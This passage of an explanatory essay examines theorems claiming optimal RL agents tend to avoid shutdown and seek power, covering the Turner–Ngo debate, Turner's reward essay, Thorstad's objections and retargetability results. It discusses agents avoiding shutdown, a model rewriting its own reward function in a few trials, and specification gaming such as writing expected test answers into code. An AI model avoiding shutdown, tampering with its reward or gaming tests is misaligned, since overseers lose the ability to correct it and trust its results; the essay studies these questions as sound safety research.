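| Value | A network's estimate of what the current policy will earn | Often the most that any policy could earn |
| State | Whatever the network receives, such as a few frames or the transcript | Everything that affects the probabilities of what happens next |
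| Policy | A network with particular weights, which samples its actions | Any rule for choosing actions, with a free choice in every state |
| Horizon | The length of an episode, or the steps collected before an update | Usually infinite, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ as its effective length |
| Reward | The number that the environment, reward model or checker returns in training | A function that the proof varies while the dynamics stay fixed |
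| Converged | The training curve has flattened | The values or the policy approach the optimal ones |

"Value" and "converged" are probably the most misleading terms. From start, the equal-chances policy has a value of 4.57 and the optimal policy has a value of 5.76. If a PPO run's curve flattens at 5.40, with an agent that always goes to off, an engineer would say the run has converged. Its value function is also accurate, but only for its own policy.

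### The optimality argument that engineers already use

Engineers who use direct preference optimization (DPO) already rely on an exact statement about optimal policies. If we ignore the limits of any particular network, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty has a formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

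Take a prompt with two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. If $p$ is the new probability of the second answer, the penalised objective is

$$p-\beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{0.1}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.5$ the exponential is 7.39, the odds are 0.82, and the second answer has probability 0.451. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponential is about 22,026 and the second answer has probability 0.9996. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the second answer.

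For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody computes the formula directly. DPO instead solves it for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and the $Z$ terms cancel when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. At $\beta=0.5$, the second answer's probability is 4.51 times its old level and the first's is 0.61 times its old level. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ recovers the reward difference of 1.

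The human choices can therefore train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this use of the closed-form solution as the method's key idea. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

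Any policy that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward that the formula derives from it. For example, if training had left the second answer's probability at 0.3, the policy would be exactly optimal at $\beta=0.5$ for a reward difference of 0.67. A trained model's optimality for this implied reward therefore doesn't show how well training worked. A claim about optimal policies is informative only when the reward is specified independently of the policy.

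By the same formula, the exchange in step 4 of the shutdown proof can fail when a starting model is involved. The orbit of the two rewards has two members. At $\beta=0.5$, the second answer has probability 0.451 under the first member and 0.015 after the swap, so the first answer is more likely under both. Swapping the rewards changes which answer is more likely only when $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 9, or $\beta$ is below about 0.455. A theorem about optimal policies under a penalty would therefore have to account for the starting model's probabilities as well as the number of outcomes. This doesn't make shutdown more or less likely in general, since a starting model could favour either side. Some recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. The starting probabilities then have no effect on which answer is optimal, but they still determine which answers the model tries first.

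### What engineers and theorists know of each other's subject

This makes it plausible that many engineers can't judge a theorem like 6.13, but the evidence is limited and consists mostly of testimony and course contents.

*Spinning Up in Deep RL*, OpenAI's web tutorial, introduces optimal value functions and Bellman's equations before policy gradients. ARENA, a training programme for engineers who want to work on AI safety, has students solve small tabular problems before they implement PPO. Nathan Lambert's *The RLHF Book* concentrates on reward models and training methods for language models. None of the three has a unit on comparing optimal policies across reward functions. But an engineer who has worked through the first two should recognise most of what the proof needs, except the orbits, which would also be new to most RL theorists.

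Part of the difficulty comes from how the theorem is presented. One critic reported spending more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, and still wanted a simple description of the environments that the main claim covers. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation. The critic did understand enough to object that randomly moving ghosts would break the Pac-Man application. A deep RL researcher, Rohin Shah, also helped find an error. Turner's original blog post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power, until Shah, who became a co-author of the 2021 paper, and the theorist Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Turner had misread one of his own results.

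*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a related paper by Turner and two co-authors, combined experiments with some theory. According to the public meta-review, all the reviewers found the experiments significant and novel, but the theory was unclear and didn't add much. Someone in the discussion suggested dropping the theory section to make room for the experiments. This may show that deep RL reviewers undervalue theory, or simply that this paper explained its theory badly.

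Shah has made the reverse complaint, about alignment researchers. A popular forum post had reported that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on a series of bandit problems kept learning after its weights were frozen. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing which gives the most reward. Some readers took the result as evidence that training could produce a hidden learning algorithm inside a network.

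Shah replied that basic theory predicts this behaviour. Suppose that one of two options always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent has ten tries. If it ignores what it has seen, its total reward is 5 on average. If it tries one option and switches after a 0, its average total is 9.5. The best policy has to use its past observations, so a well-trained agent will look as if it is learning. Shah called the post's reception a failure of the whole community, and offered as one explanation that its readers didn't know reinforcement learning.

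The post's author objected that the researchers who ran the experiments had also presented the result as a finding, and most of them had published machine-learning papers before. Another reader agreed that the post contained no new evidence but had upvoted it to encourage people to engage with academic work. So the votes are a poor measure of what readers knew. Shah also argues from optimal policies. He expects a successful training run to end up near the optimum, and uses the optimum to predict what the network will do. When another reader questioned this, he added that deep RL doesn't guarantee it and often fails without heavy tuning.

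*Bridging the Gap Between Theoretical and Practical Reinforcement Learning in Undergraduate Education* (Atif and Shaikh, 2025) comes closest to measuring anything. It compares two versions of a course at Habib University in Karachi. The 28 students in 2023 had only lectures, which spent considerable time on the mathematics of MDPs. The 26 students in 2025 also had programming labs, and their assignments combined coding with theory questions that built on the code. The average grade rose from about 81% to 88%.

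The comparison can't separate the effect of the labs from the effects of other changes to the course or differences between the two groups of students. The printed confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, at 74.4 to 87.2 and 85.4 to 91.2, although Atif and Shaikh say they don't. The grades also combine quizzes, assignments and a project, so they don't show whether the students got better at theory, coding or both. For future work, Atif and Shaikh propose standardised tests before and after the course, with tasks such as solving an MDP.

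Even those tests wouldn't show whether someone can judge a theorem. It would be easy to test this more directly by showing PPO engineers Corollary 6.14 and asking whether it applies to the five-state example with the unreliable move from hub.

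## The dispute over studying optimal policies

People who know the theorem well disagree about whether an engineer who understands Corollary 6.14 can use it to draw reliable conclusions about a trained agent. Alex Turner, who was working on early versions of the theorem, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had an early argument about this in 2020, in comments on an online forum. Turner defended the study of optimal policies, and Ngo thought it was misguided.

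### Starting at the optimum

Turner began by claiming that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which serve many different ends. He argued that because reward adds up over time, an agent that has found a way to earn it can usually earn it again, and so has a reason to protect itself and its method. He was less sure about utility functions that assign a value to an entire history of the universe, because any behaviour maximises some such function.

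The five-state example supports his point. Suppose the agent has two buttons in every state, neither button does anything in off, A or B, and we draw a random utility for each possible record of ten button presses. Half of the 1,024 records begin with going left, which leads to shutdown, so the record with the highest utility is as likely to begin with shutdown as not. Most utilities favor avoiding shutdown only when the utility has to be a sum of rewards on states, because every sequence of presses in off then gets the same score.

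Ngo replied that whether an agent acquires instrumental goals depends on how it develops. An agent that can already make long-term plans will probably acquire them if it then trains on a random reward function. A randomly initialised network trained the same way will probably get stuck early in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and never form anything like a goal. He thought people paid too little attention to the second kind of agent, since developers choose the reward functions that shape an agent before it becomes capable. Turner agreed that the path through the space of policies also matters.

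Ngo then questioned whether anyone should think about optimal policies at all. He said the optimal policy for a human would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive success, which would probably involve being born with vast knowledge, and that working out that policy doesn't help predict or change how people behave.

Turner disagreed, for three reasons. First, engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy, although he admitted in a footnote that the proofs cover tabular versions that nobody uses for real tasks. Second, anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum but supposedly works for realistic training needs a strong argument that training will stop short of the optimum. Third, optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than $\epsilon$-optimal behaviour, which falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon$. A realistic theory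 needs an analysis of $\epsilon$-optimal behaviour, and he thought it hopeless to attempt that without understanding optimal behaviour first.

His last argument is right about the order of work, since $\epsilon$ measures a distance from the optimum. But a conclusion about the optimal policy may not hold for policies that are within even a small $\epsilon$ of it. In the five-state example at $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal route is worth 5.76 and the route to off is worth 5.40, about 6% less. A deterministic policy within 0.3 of optimal must go right, but one known only to be within 0.4 could take either route, so we can't tell whether it would shut down.

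### Shah's first approximation

Rohin Shah, whose reply about the bandit experiments relied on the optimal policy, defends using it as a first approximation to what an algorithm will find. He then looks for reasons a particular training run would deviate from it. He compared this habit to a handyman's knowledge that screws tighten clockwise, which is so basic that an expert may forget to teach it.

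He named several such reasons. Tabular algorithms find the optimal policy if they explore without limit, but with limited exploration the result depends on the environment and the reward function. With a neural network, even unlimited exploration doesn't guarantee the optimal policy, because training can settle in a local optimum and the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Very sparse rewards also hinder learning. An agent that must get 20 two-way choices right before it receives any reward will do this by chance about once in a million episodes, so for a long time it has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random.

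Shah also offered a more careful version of the claim, that if researchers report results with reinforcement learning, the policy they found is probably good, because otherwise they wouldn't have published it. The approximation therefore works better for published results than for training runs in general. This may not be a serious weakness for safety questions, because companies also tend to deploy systems that work. However, a policy can be good enough to publish or sell and still fall 6% short of the optimum.

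### Ngo's cheat sheet

Ngo replied to Turner's appeal to convergence proofs that almost none of the non-trivial theoretical results hold for function approximation, so hardly any interesting agent has been proven to reach the optimum. He added that everyone prefers an algorithm that works without a proof to one that has a proof but doesn't work. He also said that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation.

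Ngo also criticized the idea of working outward from the optimum. He joked that studying $\epsilon$-optimal behaviour is only about $\epsilon$ more useful than studying optimal behaviour. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, such as that it won't take over the world. As a test, he asked Turner to imagine an emulated human in a simulation of the environment in which humans evolved, and to consider whether it is safe, how to make it safer, and what happens if you keep selecting for intelligence. Ngo expected a theory of optimal policies to make people worse at answering these questions.

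Turner was puzzled because he accepted each of these points but not the conclusion. He felt as if he had explained how a spherical cow rolls downhill and Ngo had objected that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that it's better to start with the sphere and ask which differences from real cows matter than to forbid people to think about spheres.

Ngo replied that simplicity doesn't make a model useful, and that some simple models, such as behaviourism, leave people understanding less than before. He also cited AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He called this brute-force search, which looks like intelligence only in the infinite limit. He said an optimal table is similarly "a cheat sheet" for a task, and resembles skill only in very simple cases. He compared such models to Blockhead,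 the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies, and said few people would draw conclusions about real intelligence from it.

He then used the cow analogy against Turner. In his version, Turner could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight. The model seemed to predict that the cow would roll down the hill, but it predicted that the bottom of the hill would fall into the cow. In other words, a model can give the expected answer for a reason that has nothing to do with the real object.

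To judge whether this applies to the shutdown theorem, we need to know how much of the conclusion depends on the agent's unlimited ability. Turner's most useful reply was a way to find out. Let $A$ be any training or planning algorithm that takes an environment $M$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Instead of averaging the optimal value over reward functions, as POWER does, one can average the value that $A$ actually achieves:

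$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{A(M,R)}(s,\gamma)\right]$$

Suppose the five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $A$ finds the better of A and B with probability $q$. The better one pays 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3. With the same scaling as POWER, hub is worth

$$q\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=\frac{1+q}{3}$$

and off is worth 1/2. Hub is therefore worth more than off, on average, for any algorithm that chooses better than a coin flip. This conclusion doesn't need an agent of infinite weight. For a particular reward function, the agent may have to be much better, as in the PPO example, where the threshold was 91%.

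Turner also argued that knowing what is optimal helps rule out some behavior. He couldn't predict which opening the chess champion Garry Kasparov would play, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if a person can think of a plan that serves an agent's goal better than being shut down, a much smarter agent presumably can too. Turner warned against taking this argument too far. If some convoluted series of actions would make an agent a god, it would be optimal for nearly every agent to perform it, but a real agent might never discover it, whereas it could much more easily see that surviving helps with most goals.

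Ngo ended the discussion there without a detailed answer, but he gave two reasons for his scepticism. One was that instrumental convergence is about how a trained agent pursues the goals it has learned, not about how it increases its reward during training. The other was that the goals a network might learn are very different from the set of possible reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent easily produces agents that follow rules and rarely ones that plan. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then score well without developing instrumental goals.

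Turner considered this a good point, but a different one from the complaint about optimality. He settled on the narrower claim that the theorems help to rule out behaviour in a superintelligent agent if its goals match the reward function. That condition can fail, as in an experiment Thorstad cites, where an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. In environments full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agents in such experiments are simple, but the failure is the kind Ngo described, and a theorem about the chest reward wouldn't predict it.

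### Turner's change of mind

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and he "very wrong". He called not listening to Ngo on this point "a serious error" that had made his work much less influential. He still thinks the theorems give interesting results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning, but not about optimal policies for the reward function used in training.

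Turner set out his new view of reward in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which deals mainly with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. These methods use reward to update the network's weights, making the computations that led to high reward more likely to happen again. This does not determine whether the resulting network has reward as a goal, or even represents it. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, and he did not expect policy-gradient training to produce one by default.

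Suppose an engineer trains a network on the five-state example until it always goes to A, freezes its weights, and then swaps the rewards of A and B. If the network doesn't receive the reward as an input, it still goes to A. Step 4 of the proof also swaps two rewards, but there the optimal policy changes with them. To reproduce that step with trained networks, the engineer would have to train a second network on the swapped rewards. The count of 80 to 40 therefore doesn't show how a single trained network would respond to a change in reward.

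Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button controls the updates to its network, but it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button. It might even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting updates could make it care about the button instead of rubbish. This is an instrumental convergence argument, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal. Turner now thinks such arguments should start from what an agent has learned to want, as this one does.

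In the essay, Turner also argues that the convergence theorems don't apply to people or general-purpose robots, even in spirit. Value iteration passes the value of a distant, highly rewarding state back through every state that leads to it, so if drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent that followed its estimates would have to travel there. People don't learn like this, and neither would a general-purpose robot, which would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

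Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

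### Replies to the essay

One of several serious objections to the essay concerns how widely it applies. In October 2024, someone who asked on the same forum *when is reward ever the optimization target* cited the pseudonymous writer gwern, who had disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that plan. If the five-state agent ran value iteration on a stored table of rewards before each move, swapping the rewards of A and B would immediately send it to B. Turner accepts that a system whose power comes mostly from explicit search over rewards does optimise reward. He doesn't think this is true of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which combines search with a trained network.

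The objection can be raised even against PPO. Training with a policy gradient may produce a network that carries out its own learning algorithm while it runs, and that inner algorithm may pursue reward. The recurrent networks in the bandit experiments are at least a simple version of this, since they used the rewards they had just received to decide which option to try next. If someone swapped the payoffs between two rounds, such a network would switch to the option that now gave more reward. So whether a policy-gradient method produces a network that is indifferent to reward depends on the network's inputs and the variety of its training tasks.

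Variety also matters because tasks such as mazes, sonnets and code have little in common except that each produces a reward. Turner acknowledged in the essay that training on a broad range of tasks might therefore reinforce thoughts about reward. A later commenter argued that an agent with a good model of what earns reward will score higher by working out how to get it than by relying on habits from each task, so training would favour that way of thinking. This seems to be the strongest reply, because it uses Turner's own account of reinforcement to reach the opposite prediction.

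Turner has since conceded another point about language models. His essay assumed that an agent doesn't think about reward early in training, so such thoughts aren't there to reinforce. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. In a December 2025 follow-up, he wrote that he had not understood this in 2022 and now considered reward optimisers more likely. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce one. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

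That is weak evidence about motives. A model can choose actions because they earn reward without ever tampering with the reward function, and Turner says nobody knows how to test for this reliably. He distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers to unit tests into its code. He considers specification gaming common in frontier models. It fits Shah's approximation quite well, because a policy that maximises reward for passing tests will cheat whenever cheating is the surest way to pass.

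A theorem about optimal policies describes what an agent does, whatever its reasons. One agent may go to A because it wants reward and another because it likes A, but within the five states they act identically. If an environment included every situation the agent would ever meet, and its policy were optimal in all of them, Turner's essay wouldn't change any conclusion about what it does. But training covers only some situations. At $\gamma=0.5$, for example, a network can learn to go to off, which is optimal from start, and then hardly ever visit hub. If someone later places it in hub, its training may not have determined whether it goes to A or B, whereas an optimal policy by definition makes the right choice there too.

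The argument continues. Posts on the forum were still linking to *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2026, and one from March 2026 is about simple scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking. Whether a network comes to pursue reward may therefore be a matter of degree that can be measured.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether the theorems would support fears of catastrophe even if trained agents were optimal. He separates three claims: that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization); that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit); and that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

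Thorstad attacks the support for the last of these because the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it.

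Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown. Thorstad argues that it belongs at a later stage of the argument, where it might explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but that it doesn't show that agents would try. He also points out that power in the paper's sense is compatible with harmless aims, including shutting oneself down. In the five-state example, if the designers give the off state the highest reward and we measure POWER using that reward function alone, off has more POWER than hub, so shutting down is the power-seeking choice. Neither objection depends on having a table of states, so both would still apply if someone proved the shutdown theorem for neural networks of any size.

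His Dreamland example, by contrast, does depend on how the model represents states. He replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave them. If Dreamland has eight states in the five-state example, an average-optimal agent enters it in 80% of the permutations. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the conclusion is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy technical fix for the threat. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are worth about the same to it, then we learn little from counting states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

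The second half of the dilemma is more convincing. If all eight states have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome and is best only a third of the time, just as the off state was. But the outcomes outside Dreamland might also be worth about the same to the agent, so the argument weakens the majority in both directions without showing that agents would accept shutdown. The result depends on which differences in the world the agent cares about, and a larger or more detailed table would not settle that.

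Thorstad calls another difficulty the wise fool problem. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet he thinks they model these agents with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thought. This objection is the one most closely tied to the setting of states and rewards, and probably the weakest. An MDP describes the choices open to an agent and how it values the results, not how it thinks. The model covers an agent however it reasons, provided that it maximises a sum of rewards on states. That condition excludes an agent that cares how a shutdown came about, unless the analyst splits the off state to record this.

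Thorstad's remaining objections concern the permutations of the reward function. An agent maximises the rewards it has, so it behaves the same way even if most permutations would lead it elsewhere. The number of such permutations matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead. The theorem assumes almost nothing about designers, and Thorstad thinks this underestimates them.

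In his 2026 paper, Thorstad develops this point with the choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best choice in only a quarter of the permutations of these values, and with 99 possible crimes, in only one in a hundred. His upbringing didn't pick his values at random from these permutations, so the small fraction doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Thorstad notes that the model of Turner and colleagues contains neither value learning nor a training environment. Turner's essay leads to a similar criticism from the engineering side, because an agent's goals depend on how it was trained.

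How far training can be trusted to produce decent values is an empirical question, and Thorstad's evidence on it is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A refusal in conversation shows that a model can recognise a moral reason, but not that it will act on one after long reinforcement training. Models that write the expected answers into their code could presumably also explain why that is cheating. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that nobody has shown errors of this kind growing to the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

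The 2026 paper keeps the objections about the shutdown premise, Dreamland and the permutations, but no longer lists the wise fool problem as a separate challenge. The remaining objections depend even less on whether the agent uses a table or a network.

### Where the views part

Thorstad's case would therefore still hold even if every trained network were optimal. Turner's original position, Shah's approximation and Ngo's objection differ mainly on questions that researchers can investigate, starting with how close trained policies are to optimal. The smaller the difference in value between accepting and avoiding shutdown, the closer a policy must be to optimal before the theorem constrains it. The policy must also be close to optimal in the situations the agent will face after training, some of which training may not have covered.

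Turner also said in the exchange that his theorems applied to finite environments that the agent can fully observe. A warehouse robot instead gets camera images, and its designers may have to define its reward on those. Turner expected that such a robot would probably find a wall that scores well and keep looking at it. Its best behaviour can differ completely from that of a robot that knows the state of the warehouse and is rewarded based on that state.

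The views also diverge on knowledge of the dynamics, because "optimal" can mean the best policy for an agent that already knows them or the best policy for one that has to learn them. In the bandit problem with ten tries, an agent that already knows which option gives the reward earns 10, half a point more than the best agent that has to find out. Shah's prediction about the recurrent network used the second meaning. Ngo's imaginary human, born with all useful knowledge, fits the first, as does the optimal policy in Turner's theorem. The difference is small in the bandit, but if a single wrong trial can destroy the agent, the best learner may avoid regions of the environment that the fully informed policy would enter.

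## Theorems that drop the assumption of optimality

Turner and Ngo argued about whether an analysis that starts from optimal policies can teach us anything about trained agents. A third view is that the conclusion about shutdown doesn't need optimality, so the theorem can be kept by replacing that assumption, which trained agents don't satisfy, with one they might. Turner developed this view with Prasad Tadepalli, a coauthor of the 2021 paper, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022). Other researchers have since replaced different assumptions.

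### Decision rules that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli treat a decision procedure as a function that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a list of utilities, and returns the probability $p(X\mid\theta)$ that the agent ends up with an outcome in the set $X$. The procedure may be a simple formula, a planner, or a whole training run that turns a reward function into a network.

Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes, such as being shut down, and $B$ a larger one. A parameter favours $A$ if it makes the agent more likely to end up in $A$ than in $B$. The box is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ by $n$ permutations if these conditions hold in every orbit:

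1. Each of the $n$ permutations turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$.
2. The permuted parameter is still one that the box accepts.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then gives, for every orbit,

$$\left|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\;\ge\;n\,\left|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}\right|$$

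The proof is a counting argument. Suppose $K$ members of an orbit favour $A$. Each of the $n$ permutations maps different parameters to different parameters, so it sends these members to $K$ different ones that favour $B$. By condition 3, the $n$ resulting groups don't overlap, so at least $nK$ members favour $B$. The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises anything.

The theorem also shows that many exchanges guarantee a larger majority than a single exchange does, which the 2021 paper had left open. For the Pac-Man position with 1,000 other final states, the upper bound on the share of permutations in which immediate death is best falls from one half to 1 in 1,001.

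Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the count with a smaller Pac-Man problem. The game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of ending with the ghost under three decision rules. A maximiser takes the best outcome. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is its utility and the temperature $T$ is 1. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with utility at least 3.

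| Ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0 |

The maximiser chooses the ghost in the first two rows. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's, or with the apple's, turns those two rows into the other four, with no repeats. The Boltzmann chooser leans the same way as the maximiser in every row. The satisficer is tied in four rows and favours the fruit in the other two. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that every rule they tabulate has a strict preference in two thirds of the permutations, which is wrong for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds for it, because it doesn't favour the ghost in any row.

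Each column averages one third by symmetry. If a rule depends only on the utilities and not on which outcome has them, every outcome has each utility equally often, so on average the rule chooses each of the three equally often. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. Their theorem covers an agent that samples a few options and takes the best of them, and even one that always takes the worst. The tendency to avoid the ghost therefore has little to do with intelligence.

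The paper's example of a rule that isn't retargetable is the "stubborn" one, which goes to the ghost whatever the utilities are. Choosing uniformly at random does qualify, and so would always taking the cherry, although changing the utilities affects neither rule. Condition 1 holds trivially for both because no parameter makes them favour the ghost. "Retargetable" here means only that the rule can't be stuck on the smaller set.

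### Montezuma's Revenge

A training run can't be evaluated row by row like a formula. To argue about training, Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with deadly traps and rare rewards. They trained no agent for this argument, which is analytic and relies on other people's published results for its claims about existing algorithms.

The example begins with the player's first move, a choice among five actions. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the highest, it picks something other than "down" in four fifths of the permutations. If every action except "down" is fatal, an agent whose reward depends on where it ends up will usually choose "down", because the rest of the game can only be reached that way. The same theorem supports opposite predictions, depending on whether the permutations move rewards between actions or between later outcomes. An engineer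 applying it to a trained agent first has to decide which case holds, and rewards in practice are often a mixture of both.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider a planner that receives a reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000 and always finds the best one. Leaving the first room makes many more screens possible than staying in it, because the score, the inventory and the surroundings can all vary. The planner therefore leaves for most reward functions. But five actions over 1,000 steps allow about $10^{699}$ sequences, and they accept that nobody searches them all.

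For reinforcement learning they assume a simpler reward, given at the end of the episode, which adds a fixed weight for each key, sword, torch or amulet in the inventory. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the weights, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, they argue, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword.

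This step has a gap. According to the paper, an agent that explores the extra rooms can also finish with both a sword and a key. When both weights are positive, that gives more reward than a key alone, so an agent that chose the best outcome it could reach would leave under every choice of weights. The swap matters only for a learner that sometimes settles for one item. Either way, the argument assumes that training explores widely and then finds a high-reward outcome among those explored. This assumption is weaker than optimality over the whole game, but it's still a claim about training that someone would have to check.

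Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better algorithms will be more retargetable, since being able to learn whatever task the reward specifies is part of what makes an algorithm good. They expect agents trained with such algorithms to tend to seek power in the real world once they can carry out the complicated plans this requires. The claim about retargetability seems reasonable. Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, can solve the game, and it would presumably respond to many more reward functions than DQN does.

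Exploration also changes the result in the five-state example. Suppose the agent settles on an action in start while it still picks at random in hub, as PPO may do when its initial policy is uniform. With $\gamma$ near 1, the value of going right is then the average of the rewards in A and B instead of the larger one. Under the original rewards, this agent goes right in 64 permutations and to off in 52, with 4 ties, while the optimal policy goes right in 80 and to off in 40. With the widely spaced rewards, from 0 down to −1000, the agent goes to off in 80 permutations and right in only 40. Theorem 3.6 rules out that count for any learner that is retargetable from off to the other two endings, so this learner can't be retargetable in that way.

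Other kinds of suboptimality weaken the result less. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches a rule with a majority, it will have that majority after finitely many steps, and they mention value iteration. This happens in the original orbit at $\gamma=0.9$. After one sweep, the permutations split 60 to 60. After eight sweeps, they split 74 to 46 in favour of going right, although the original rewards still send the agent to off. From the twelfth sweep on, the split is 80 to 40. So whether a learner's errors lean towards shutdown matters more than how far it is from optimal.

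### Goals that fit the training data

Retargetability concerns what training on other rewards would have produced, but an engineer usually has one reward function and one network, and wants to know what the network will do in a situation that training never covered. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

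Their theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal that can be written as a reward function, that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and that the agent then pursues it optimally. It also assumes that the agent is in an unfamiliar state from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training, and that one action there shuts it down. Finally, it requires that rewards are never negative and that $\gamma$ is high.

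Permuting the rewards of unvisited states keeps a goal in the compatible set, because training didn't constrain those rewards. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning makes shutdown no longer optimal. If there are $n$ such states, Theorem 3.6 applies with $n$ swaps, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals.

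Krakovna and Kramar also change the model of shutdown. The agent collects the reward for being off once, not at every step as in the 2021 paper. Let start in the five-state example be the unfamiliar state, and let off pay only once. At $\gamma=0.9$, shutdown is optimal only if

$$r_{\text{off}}\;\ge\;r_{\text{hub}}+9\max(r_A,r_B)$$

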